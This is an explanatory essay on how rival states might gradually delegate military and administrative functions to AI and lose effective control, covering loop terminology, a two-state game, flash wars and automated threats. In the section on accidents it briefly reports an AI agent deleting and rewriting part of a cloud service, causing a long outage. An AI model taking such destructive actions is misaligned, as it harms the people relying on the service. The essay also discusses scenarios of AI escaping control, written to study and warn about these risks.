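# Competitive delegation of state functions to AI and the gradual loss of national control

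## What it would mean for a state to lose control by delegating

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information, recommend actions and, in some weapons, act. Each such use moves part of a decision from officials to software. Some writers argue that competing states will keep handing over decisions one at a time, because each fears being slower or less efficient than its rivals. Governments could then end up unable to direct their own armed forces, economies or administrations. In these writers' view, this could happen without a machine seizing power or an AI system becoming superhuman overnight. As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), working alone or in large teams, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

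For example, an imaginary air-defence command has the job of watching a stretch of sky, telling airliners from missiles and shooting down the missiles. Over about ten years, it introduces AI in four steps.

At first the software only sorts radar tracks. It labels each one as an airliner, a friendly aircraft, a drone, a missile or a flock of birds, and moves the worrying ones to the top of the screen. The officers still have the raw radar picture, and most of them learned to read it before the software arrived, so they can check a label that looks odd. They also still make every decision to fire. If the software works poorly, they can switch it off and return to the old routine within a shift, though the work will be slower and need more staff.

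Next the software recommends which tracks to shoot at, with which interceptors, and in what order. An officer approves each shot. Software that ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides is called a decision-support system. The officer can still stop a shot by refusing it, but now sees a ranking and perhaps a confidence score, with little sense of how the software produced them from thousands of signals. To take the task back, the command would need people who can plan an engagement by hand, and it has fewer of them after some years of approving good recommendations.

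Then a rival starts practising raids with large numbers of cheap drones and missiles, and approving each shot individually becomes the bottleneck. The command changes the default so that the system fires unless an officer stops it. How useful this veto is depends on how much time the officer has. A missile flying at one kilometre a second, first seen forty kilometres out, leaves forty seconds to assess and intercept it. If twenty arrive together, an officer checking them in turn would have two seconds for each, including the time to spot a software error. On a quiet night, with one slow unidentified aircraft on the screen, the same officer has several minutes. Going back to individual approval would mean retraining crews and accepting that more of a raid gets through.

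Finally, the system fires without human approval. Commanders set the rules in advance and read the log afterwards. They can explain the rules, but often not why the system fired a particular shot. They can stop it only by switching off the battery, which during a raid would leave whatever lies behind it undefended. The officers who planned engagements by hand have retired, the training school has dropped the course, and the rival has scaled its raids to what the machines can handle. A minister could still order a return to human control, but would have to answer for the resulting casualties.

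Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or influence it so strongly that officials rarely depart from its advice. By that definition, the command may have delegated target selection as early as the second step, while an officer was still approving every shot. Effective control is the ability of the responsible officials to understand a decision, to stop it in the time available, and to take the function back. Reversal cost is what the state would lose by returning the function to people. In the example, that loss is staff hours at first and, by the end, missiles that nobody intercepts. Officials also lose the parts of effective control at different rates. They lose understanding early, keep the power to stop a shot until the default changes, and gradually lose the capacity to take the function back throughout, without anyone deciding to give it up.

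### In, on and out of the loop

These steps are usually described by the person's role. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if the system acts by itself but the person can stop it, and out of the loop if the system acts without human involvement in the decision. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* draws the same distinctions for nuclear weapons.

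The best-known official wording is in the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which never uses the word "loop". The Department classified weapons by what they can do once someone has activated them. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank them and time the shot. Human-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that has called for a broad ban, pointed out in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human can override it.

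So the imaginary command stays semi-autonomous through its first two steps and becomes autonomous when it changes the default. That change could be fairly easy to make under the 2012 policy, which let supervised autonomous weapons defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" without special review, provided they did not select people as targets. A battery that fired without human supervision would have needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Department's 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator", and the text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reads "an operator".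 The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so the edit matters less than it may seem to.

The categories are useful for identifying who does what, but much less useful for measuring effective control. A supervisor with two seconds per missile gets the same label as one with ten minutes. The Department also required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions off, but a directive cannot establish whether people can use them under pressure.

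### Authority that survives on paper

Everyone in the air-defence story keeps their legal powers. The minister remains answerable, and the commander may order the system off at any time. But this formal authority can outlast effective control by years, because laws and organisation charts do not show whether anyone still has the time, knowledge or staff to use it.

A gap between a state's legal authority and its ability to act can open without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during normal business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians. It had legal authority over its airspace at all times but could respond on its own only during business hours.

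Human approval can also become a formality, even when several people are involved. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with an allegedly AI-written slogan on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, and many Koreans took it as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some had signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The stakes were low, and lax office procedure was as much at fault as AI.

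*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people who are paying attention might reach the same point. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, calls the mechanism pressured delegation. Students use AI because other students do, and companies adopt it because their competitors have. He then considers a military commander whose adversary has AI-enhanced command and control. The commander's own AI system achieves his goals by means he cannot follow, and it repeatedly gives him good advice on what to do next. Aguirre asks at what point the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

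The case of Aguirre's commander is hard because the advice is good. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt "automation bias", but the commander may have no such evidence. It is sensible on each occasion to defer to a system that is usually right, but doing so leaves the commander less and less able to recognise when it is wrong.

### A sudden failure or a slow transfer

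Most public discussion of losing control to AI concerns a different event, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build their own successors, each generation speeds up the next, and people face something they cannot contain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, tell scholars of international relations that a state might hope to dominate the others through superintelligence, but a superintelligence that escaped control could dominate them all. This scenario relies on a capability threshold, a level of AI ability beyond which control is supposed to fail suddenly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, illustrate the speed with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the whole effort ran only ten times faster than today's,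 a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They add that there may be only one chance to get it right.

The slow picture has no such moment. Its main proponents have each applied it to a different scale. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, applied it to war, where automation could lead to a "flash war" in which systems on both sides start or escalate fighting by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply it to states, whose economies and militaries come to depend on AI through small, apparently sensible decisions until halting the systems would put national security at risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends it to whole societies, where people lose influence because AI replaces them in the roles that made institutions depend on them. Aguirre describes the pressure behind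 delegation, which is that participants who hold back would be at too great a disadvantage.

The slow picture still requires further progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that outcompete people in almost every social function, and Aguirre's commander has a system far more capable than a radar classifier. Neither account requires a sudden jump in capability. Capability can rise smoothly, and control can erode without failing on any particular date.

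The pictures also call for different evidence. Someone worried about a threshold tests what the AI system can do and whether it misbehaves. Someone worried about slow transfer would learn more from visiting the air-defence command, counting the officers who can still plan an engagement by hand and asking what would happen if they had to do it for a week. The command could fail that inspection even if its AI system behaved perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that getting individual AI systems to follow their designers' intentions would not be enough.

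The two pictures are compatible. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains both, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race towards superintelligence to hasten the automation of warfare. A government that had already delegated many of its functions to AI would presumably also be less able to respond to a sudden failure.

### Why no hostile machine is needed

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin and colleagues, offers the most careful definition of control: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To do this, a person or an institution needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever happens. The air-defence command handed over that cycle roughly in order: sensing once the software began to sort tracks, deciding once officers stopped questioning its recommendations, and intervening once the default changed.

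Their framework implies that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. Suppose relations with the rival thaw and the government wants to let certain unidentified aircraft pass. The battery's software is not designed to prevent this. But nobody in the command can say with confidence how a new rule would interact with the rest, the contractor says the change would take three years, and the ministry drops the idea. The government has lost the ability to change its policy on its own airspace, though the software has gained no control. Chin and colleagues describe this kind of hardening, in which the expense of changing or replacing an AI system discourages its owner from revising the goals it serves.

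The same definition also supports the best objection to the pessimistic reading. If control means reliably getting what one aims for, and the aim is to stop missiles, then a battery that fires on its own and stops more missiles has given the state more control. Chin and colleagues would not dismiss this, since people who could buy matches became better at lighting fires even though they forgot how to do it by rubbing sticks together. They answer that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The state may gain control over whether its bases survive while its officers lose control over whom they shoot at. In a war of survival, a government could reasonably accept that trade. It looks worse in a crisis that leaders are trying to end, because one unwanted shot may undo a negotiation and they need a system that stops when told to.

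### Accident, dependence and permanent loss

People arguing about AI and the state often conflate outcomes that differ greatly in severity and in how they could be prevented.

An accident is a failure in a particular case, such as the battery shooting down an airliner. People die, but the government can still ground the system, change the rules and dismiss someone. Chin and colleagues cite a civilian example from December 2025, when an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. The 2012 directive is mainly a policy against accidents. The Department of Defense wanted to prevent "unintended engagements" and hijacking by outsiders, and the directive does not address how hard it would be to reverse a delegation. Accidents can spread, however, and the response may do more harm than the fault. In one of Chin and colleagues' hypothetical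 cases, a government finds that its AI border monitoring has become unreliable and sends troops to the frontier while engineers repair it, which alarms the neighbouring state into mobilising.

A state can become dependent on an AI system that works well, if giving it up would be harmful. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, resolving queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for its staff. Klarna cut back on hiring. Service on unusual cases then deteriorated, and its chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could bear the reversal because experienced people were available outside the company and no competitor could destroy it while it recruited them.

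Losing skills makes it harder for a state to take back a function it has delegated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57 per cent of them after the assistant was removed without warning, compared with 73 per cent among people who never had one. Fraction problems are very different from air defence, and a short experiment cannot show how ten years of reliance would affect trained staff, but the result does suggest that skills can begin to decline early.

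Permanent loss would mean that responsible officials could not take the function back without doing damage the state would not survive, or that nobody remained in a position to make the choice. The published arguments that this could happen rely on analogies that show only dependence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI to power grids, which a society cannot shut off without immense harm, but people run power grids and governments regulate them. Aguirre writes that the AI systems running things could no more be turned off than oil companies or the internet, but governments have taxed, broken up and nationalised oil companies while depending on them.

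Dependence becomes a permanent loss of control only if something always prevents the state from risking the period of weakness that reversal requires. An air-defence command at peace with its neighbours could close a battery for a year, reopen the training course and accept slower interception while the new crews learned. If a rival had automated strike forces, the command could not risk a month of slower interception. How dangerous it is for either side to reverse delegation depends on what the other has fielded.

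## Why rival states might delegate more than any of them wants

When one state automates its air defences, its neighbours have to reconsider their own. The argument that this could carry all of them further than they want to go has five premises:

1. Delegating a function to AI makes a state faster or saves it money.
2. Rivals can copy the step.
3. A state that abstains while its rivals delegate is worse off.
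4. Some of the harm from a failure falls on other states.
5. Taking a delegated function back is expensive.

If all five hold, a government can make a defensible decision every time and still end up in a position it would have rejected at the outset. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies it to speed. He quotes Robert Work, who as US deputy defence secretary asked in 2016 how his country would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than its own people, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this to poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

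To an official, giving in to the pressure to delegate looks like ordinary diligence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that turning down a faster and perhaps cheaper system can seem irresponsible to anyone charged with national security.

### A game with two states

A small game shows when the premises lead states to delegate more than any of them wants. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

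Two states each decide whether to delegate one function to AI, such as the authority to fire interceptors. If only one delegates, it gains *a* and the other loses *b*. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out. Each delegation, by either state, also adds a probability *q* of an accident in which each state would lose *L*, so it adds an expected loss of *qL* for each of them.

| *a* | *b* | *qL* | Both keep human control | The state that delegates alone | The state that alone holds back | Both delegate |
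|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 | −11 | −12 |

In the top row, if the rival keeps human control, a state gets 2 by delegating and 0 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the state gets −6 by delegating too and −8 by holding back. Delegating is better in both cases, so both states delegate and each gets −6, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state would delegate even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

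In the middle row a solo lead is worth only 2, less than the accident risk that comes with it. Each state now prefers to keep human control if the other does, but would still rather delegate than be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and with these numbers it should delegate if it thinks the chance of its rival delegating is above one in three. Both states could therefore end up delegating only because each fears that the other will. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the same mechanism in a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money.

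In the bottom row, the risk is 6, which is more than a state can gain by delegating or lose by abstaining. So neither state delegates, whatever it expects the other to do.

The fourth premise, that harm spills over, doubles the damage but doesn't change either state's choice, because a state looking after itself ignores the harm it does to its rival. If an accident in the top row hurt only the state whose system failed, both would still delegate, and each would end at −3. But spillover does give each state a stake in how its rival runs its forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes the odd-sounding suggestion that the best arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep human control. In the top row, a state that has already delegated gets 2 if its rival holds back and −6 if it doesn't, so the rival's restraint is worth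 8 to it.

Some benefits of delegation don't depend on what rivals do. A cheaper tax office, for example, saves money whether or not neighbouring states have one. If every state that delegates in the top row also saves 7, both end at 1, which is better than the 0 they would get from restraint, so they have delegated a lot but no more than they wanted. The trap is therefore most plausible when a system's value depends on beating a rival's, as with weapons and intelligence, and less plausible for routine administration.

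The result also changes if the states look several years ahead. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and a state in the top row delegates first, leads for one year, and then faces a rival that has copied it for the next four years. It averages −4.4 a year, compared with 0 if both had waited. A government that expects its rival to copy it quickly has a reason to hold back, so the second premise can work against the conclusion. This restraint requires each side to see what the other has done, which may be difficult. It also fails if a one-year lead is enough to win a war, or if ministers don't expect to be in office when the rival catches up.

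### Small risks taken many times

The game covers a single function, while states delegate many. Suppose two states each take ten steps, and each step carries an independent 3 per cent risk of a serious accident. The chance of completing all twenty without a serious accident is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent, which leaves about a 46 per cent chance of at least one.

An official who approves one step sees a risk of 3 per cent, while an auditor who reviews one country's whole programme sees a risk of about 26 per cent. The combined risk across both countries is 46 per cent, but no official is responsible for assessing it.

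The total depends heavily on the risk assumed for each step, and at 0.3 per cent a step it falls to about 6 per cent. It is also doubtful that the systems would fail independently. If all twenty shared one flaw, the chance of any accident would be lower than the calculation suggests, but several systems might fail on the same day. The risk could also be higher than calculated, because systems that are safe separately may be dangerous when they react to one another, and a step-by-step review would miss that.

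A state may still be able to take an AI system out of use after a serious accident. The accumulated risk threatens national control only if states keep delegating after accidents because stopping would put them at too great a disadvantage against their rivals.

### Whether states are racing at all

How much a state loses by abstaining depends on what its rivals are doing, and analysts disagree about that. Scharre argued in 2021 that no AI arms race existed. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires comparable rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget.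 AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most private investment in it was unrelated to weapons.

The spending estimate is six years old and can't be relied on for 2026. The rest of Scharre's argument holds up better. He thought the competition was dangerous even without a spending race, because two militaries could keep automating to match each other's reaction times without either gaining an advantage.

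Talk of a race may itself do damage. Rendall and colleagues describe a narrative in the United States that a race with China is under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though a government can stay out of that race and still automate its army. But in an assurance game, talk of a race leads each side to expect the other to delegate more, and those expectations alone determine whether they reach the good outcome or the bad one. Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an arms race because such claims encourage rivals to take shortcuts in testing.

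### Machines that fail their owners

An unreliable weapon is most dangerous to the side using it. A battery might shoot down its own side's aircraft, for example, and Scharre accepts that militaries have strong reasons to want systems they can trust and control. If militaries judged this danger correctly, many functions would belong in the bottom row of the table, where neither state delegates.

States may misjudge the risk of accidents. Nobody knows the accident rate of a technology still in development, and institutions under pressure to deliver can convince themselves that it is low. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. The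 programme continued despite four crashes during development that killed 30 people in all.

Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would close a civilian business. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all US military deaths in that period. A military used to such losses might accept an AI system that sometimes kills its own side if the system wins battles.

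Leaders can tolerate even more risk when they believe that the alternative is defeat. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts two attitudes from the twentieth century. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A few years later, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials in a race to superintelligence could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Delegating air defence is a much smaller gamble, but there too a rational government will accept a higher risk of accidents as the consequences of being left behind get worse.

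Owners want their AI systems to be reliable, which restrains delegation. This restraint probably works well in peacetime for systems that fail often and visibly, but it works less well for rare failures that testers have never seen, or when a war is going badly.

### How much speed is worth

Another objection to the first premise is that wars usually depend less on speed, which wins engagements, than on production, supply, allies and the willingness to go on fighting. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in 1941 but lost the war to a country that could build far more ships and aircraft. A state that took a few seconds longer than its enemy to make battlefield decisions might be at little disadvantage over a long war.

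Scharre's own account partly supports this objection. He thinks people and machines make the best decisions together, given the limits of AI when he wrote, but that machines do better alone in some areas, such as speed. Speed already makes automation necessary for only a narrow set of tasks, chiefly the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. A state could automate those tasks and leave the rest to people.

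He worries that the narrow area will spread. Some Chinese military scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decisions, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". Leaders who can't decide as fast as the enemy's forces act have trouble limiting or ending a conflict, even if they would win a long war. A government also has to survive the opening hours to benefit from its factories. The objection is therefore strong against automating a whole campaign and weak against automating the defence of an airfield. Much of the disagreement is about cases in between, such as choosing targets for a long-range strike, where a delay of a few hours for thought may be harmless in one war and very damaging in another.

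### Slow organisations

Procurement, training and office politics can slow the adoption of even a useful system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work of a foreign ministry or a general staff is similarly open-ended.

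Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) raises a deeper doubt, denying that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If this is right, a government could delegate a great deal and still need officials throughout.

A military programme can be slow overall and still rush a critical step, as Scharre argued in anticipating the objection that militaries are too slow to rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice". Rivalry is also one of the few forces that reliably overcome bureaucratic habits, so peacetime delays may not persist in a crisis.

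Slow adoption gives states time to test systems, train supervisors and negotiate with rivals. But an organisation that takes ten years to hand over a function to AI may need as long to take it back, since the same procurement rules and training pipelines slow both changes.

### How a step becomes hard to undo

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the most explicit account of the fifth premise, under the heading "Erosion of Control". It begins with self-reinforcing dependence. Firms use AI for email and paperwork, then for projects and whole departments, then for supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up.

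The next stage is irreversible entanglement, in which essential infrastructure and markets depend on automated processes, people have lost the skills to run them, and shutting the systems down would cut off people's livelihoods.

Cession of authority comes next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's earlier examples are commercial, but their example here is defence. They argue that a military without AI would be outmatched, so the government has to rely on automated defences, and effective control passes to the AI systems.

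The sequence is plausible, but the case for it consists of reasoning and an analogy to power grids, with no measured example of a function that has passed through all three stages. The argument also omits a difference between the pressure on companies and the pressure on states. A company that refuses AI may lose its customers to competitors and go bankrupt, but states rarely disappear that way. Many have survived for decades with inefficient ministries and second-rate armies, protected by allies, geography or nuclear weapons. A state with such protection can refuse some steps that a company could not.

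Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that could work even without bankruptcy. In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, people and firms stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over the task. A young officer who thinks that software will soon plan every engagement has little reason to spend five years learning to do it. Returning to human control can therefore become harder before the machines are any good at the task.

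In the game, the cost of retraining and rebuilding can make a bad outcome last. Two states with payoffs of −6 would each gain 6 by agreeing to return to 0. But if that return cost each of them 7, neither would sign, even if they trusted each other completely. The best time to agree on restraint is therefore early, when the dangers are still speculative and an agreement looks least necessary.

### States that no longer need their citizens

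Rivalry between states also affects a government's relationship with its own people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that states have treated citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. In exchange, governments gave them schooling, legal protection and votes. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order.

AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines produce most of the output, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to educate its workers or listen to them. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, a government no longer depends on people who might side with protesters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Such governments tax their citizens little, are less accountable to them, and can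 buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

On this account, states would delegate state functions to AI because they compete with one another, want cheaper administration, and want officials who don't take bribes, build private power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Only the first reason depends on a foreign rival, so a treaty between governments would leave the other two in place.

The rentier comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because it shows a government gaining independence from its citizens while the rulers who receive the oil money remain in charge. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make about taxes and soldiers is also consistent with power passing to a few people who use machines as tools. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal study of whether AI would keep treating people well once it no longer needed them, covers this possibility.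 If AI remains a tool, the stronger party in the model is the group that controls it, and everyone else's position depends on how much that group cares about them. Laws would still protect people if they remained binding after people lost their leverage. Whether institutions that rely on leverage last depends on how the losses they can impose compare with what the AI can produce.

That outcome would be terrible for most citizens, but the government would still be able to direct its own state. To show how it could lose that ability, Kulveit and colleagues need a further step, in which politicians nominally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Anyone who wants to check the answers needs more AI to do it. The few people at the top could then be in the position of Aguirre's commander, approving advice they cannot assess.

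Jedlička objects that people would notice and fight back. In his reading, feedback only makes matters worse in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret new technologies, organise for and against them, and sometimes refuse them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must decide to walk through.

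This is a good criticism of any forecast that assumes a trend will continue unchanged, but it is weaker against the international part of the argument. Protest might stop one government from automating its police while a rival government that faces less opposition, or ignores it, carries on. Jedlička expects regimes to diverge and adopt AI at different speeds, and he counts lock-in among the mechanisms that forecasters should include. That divergence could increase the disadvantage of holding back for the country where protest succeeded.

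### Rulers who want to stay in charge

Political leaders, especially autocrats, spend much of their energy on keeping power. A ruler who rotates his generals so that none becomes too popular seems unlikely to hand the army to software he doesn't understand. If leaders guard their control this jealously, delegation should stop well before they lose it.

Rulers have always had to delegate, and generals can stage coups. An AI system that follows orders may look safer, which is the attraction that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An autocrat's fear of his own people could lead him to automate faster than a democrat would. Whether he ends up with more control depends on whether he can tell that the system is still obeying him. It also depends on who maintains the system, since he might come to rely on engineers he doesn't know instead of a general he does.

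Good AI advisers might also help leaders keep control. A system aligned with its users' goals could explain its recommendations, warn users about skills they were losing and refuse to let them rubber-stamp a decision. Chin and colleagues allow for something like this, since in their framework people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A test at launch might show that no single piece of advice could do much harm, but two years later advice of the same quality could do a great deal, because the user has stopped asking anyone else. So aligned advisers could preserve control only for officials who keep checking them. Competition discourages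 checking, because it takes time and the advice is usually right.

### Giving up control on purpose

So far states have delegated despite losing control. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a state might sometimes want to lose control. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together and one wants something from the other, a threat to jump is absurd. But if he moves closer to the edge, he increases the risk that both will fall, and his partner may give in.

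Handing the decision to someone else can have the same effect. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and if one visibly throws out the steering wheel, only the other can swerve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this to AI. The prospect of suicide does not deter a computer, so a leader who has switched on an automated launch system makes a more believable threat than one who still has to decide. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan similarly delegated nuclear launch authority to commanders in various circumstances, and the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated the path to a launch order.

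Schwartz and Horowitz tested how UK members of parliament and two samples of the British public respond to automated threats. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against helping. Some read an ambiguous threat, others an explicit nuclear threat, and others an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out. Respondents found both explicit threats more believable than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. Automating the explicit threat increased its effect in all three samples, though not consistently across measures. Automation also had drawbacks for the state making the threat. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one led the public to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more inclined to support military spending.

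The experiment measured how people react to a story about someone else's weapons, which is weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide whether to build its own. Even in that setting, the effect of automation was uneven. But the logic matters because it removes one of the usual reasons not to delegate. The chance of a disastrous accident normally deters a state from automating. Here that chance makes the threat effective, and a system that its owner could easily switch off would not frighten a rival. A state bargaining in this way wants its delegation to be hard to reverse and wants its rival to know that. If both states do this in the same crisis, neither can back down.

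Rendall and colleagues think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state has the most to gain from looking unable to back down and has reason to doubt that its leaders would survive a first strike.

### Whether AI would make rivals understand each other better

Many of these dangers come from states misreading one another, and AI might reduce that. Better sensors and analysis could detect attacks earlier and distinguish them from false alarms, which would give leaders more time. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might also suffer less from the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement, help to monitor arms control agreements, and let states make binding commitments. Better information about a rival's restraint could help in the assurance game, where both sides lack it.

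There are also several reasons to doubt that AI would make crises safer. AI abilities advance unevenly, so a system could be excellent at tracking missiles but miss something about an opponent's intentions that any diplomat would grasp. Kenneth Payne has suggested that an AI that took its opponents for purely rational actors might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. AI systems also pick up human biases from their training data, and an adversary who learns how a system interprets information can deceive it. The effect would depend largely on how states use the technology. Software that gives a president ten more minutes to think makes a flash war less likely, but that benefit disappears if a general staff uses the ten minutes to launch sooner.

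AI also gives rival states something new to misjudge. Satellite photographs can show an analyst how many missile launchers a neighbour has, but not how many still need a person's approval to fire. Rendall and colleagues expect different states to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power, so two sides might each go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

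## Past cases of machine-speed interaction and automated command

Leaders who misread a rival have often had time to discover the mistake, by telephone, through an ambassador or by watching what the rival did next. In a flash war, fighting would start or spread too quickly for them to do so. None of the writers who warn of flash wars reports that one has happened. They base their warnings on a stock-market crash and a few incidents in which a decision depended on both soldiers and a machine.

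Autonomous weapons were compared with automated markets before the term "flash war" came into use. In April 2015, as governments met in Geneva to discuss these weapons, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) ran a photograph of New York traders at work the day after the 2010 crash above a plea that people keep the decision to go to war. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research used "flash war" in a primer for diplomats, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), to describe what might follow if armed forces spread autonomy across a battlefield and then shortened the time between decision and action. The primer referred readers to a 2016 talk by Scharre and to Altmann and Sauer's *Speed Kills* (2016). Scharre developed the idea in his book *Army of None* and in a magazine article, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

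### How two sensible rules can start a fight

A flash war can start without a malfunction, as in a scenario from United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*. One side's AI estimates a 70 per cent chance of aggression and adopts a defensive posture. The other side's AI classifies the new posture as a sign of imminent attack and responds. The first AI then counts that response as evidence that its estimate was right.

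Automated systems can escalate a conflict because of the rules they follow, and their speed takes away the chance to change those rules. Suppose each side's system answers the other's last move with one that is 20 per cent larger, because its commanders want a small margin of safety. After thirty answers, the latest move is about 237 times as large as the first. If officers take ten minutes over each answer, the exchange lasts five hours, and somebody will probably notice that the two sides are only reacting to each other. If machines take two seconds, it lasts a minute. If each answer were instead 20 per cent smaller than the move before it, the exchange would die out at either speed.

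Scharre thinks states would accept this danger because they are competing to react faster, the same race behind Robert Work's question about faster rivals. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said commanders might end up like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to step into the play. He expects this to take decades.

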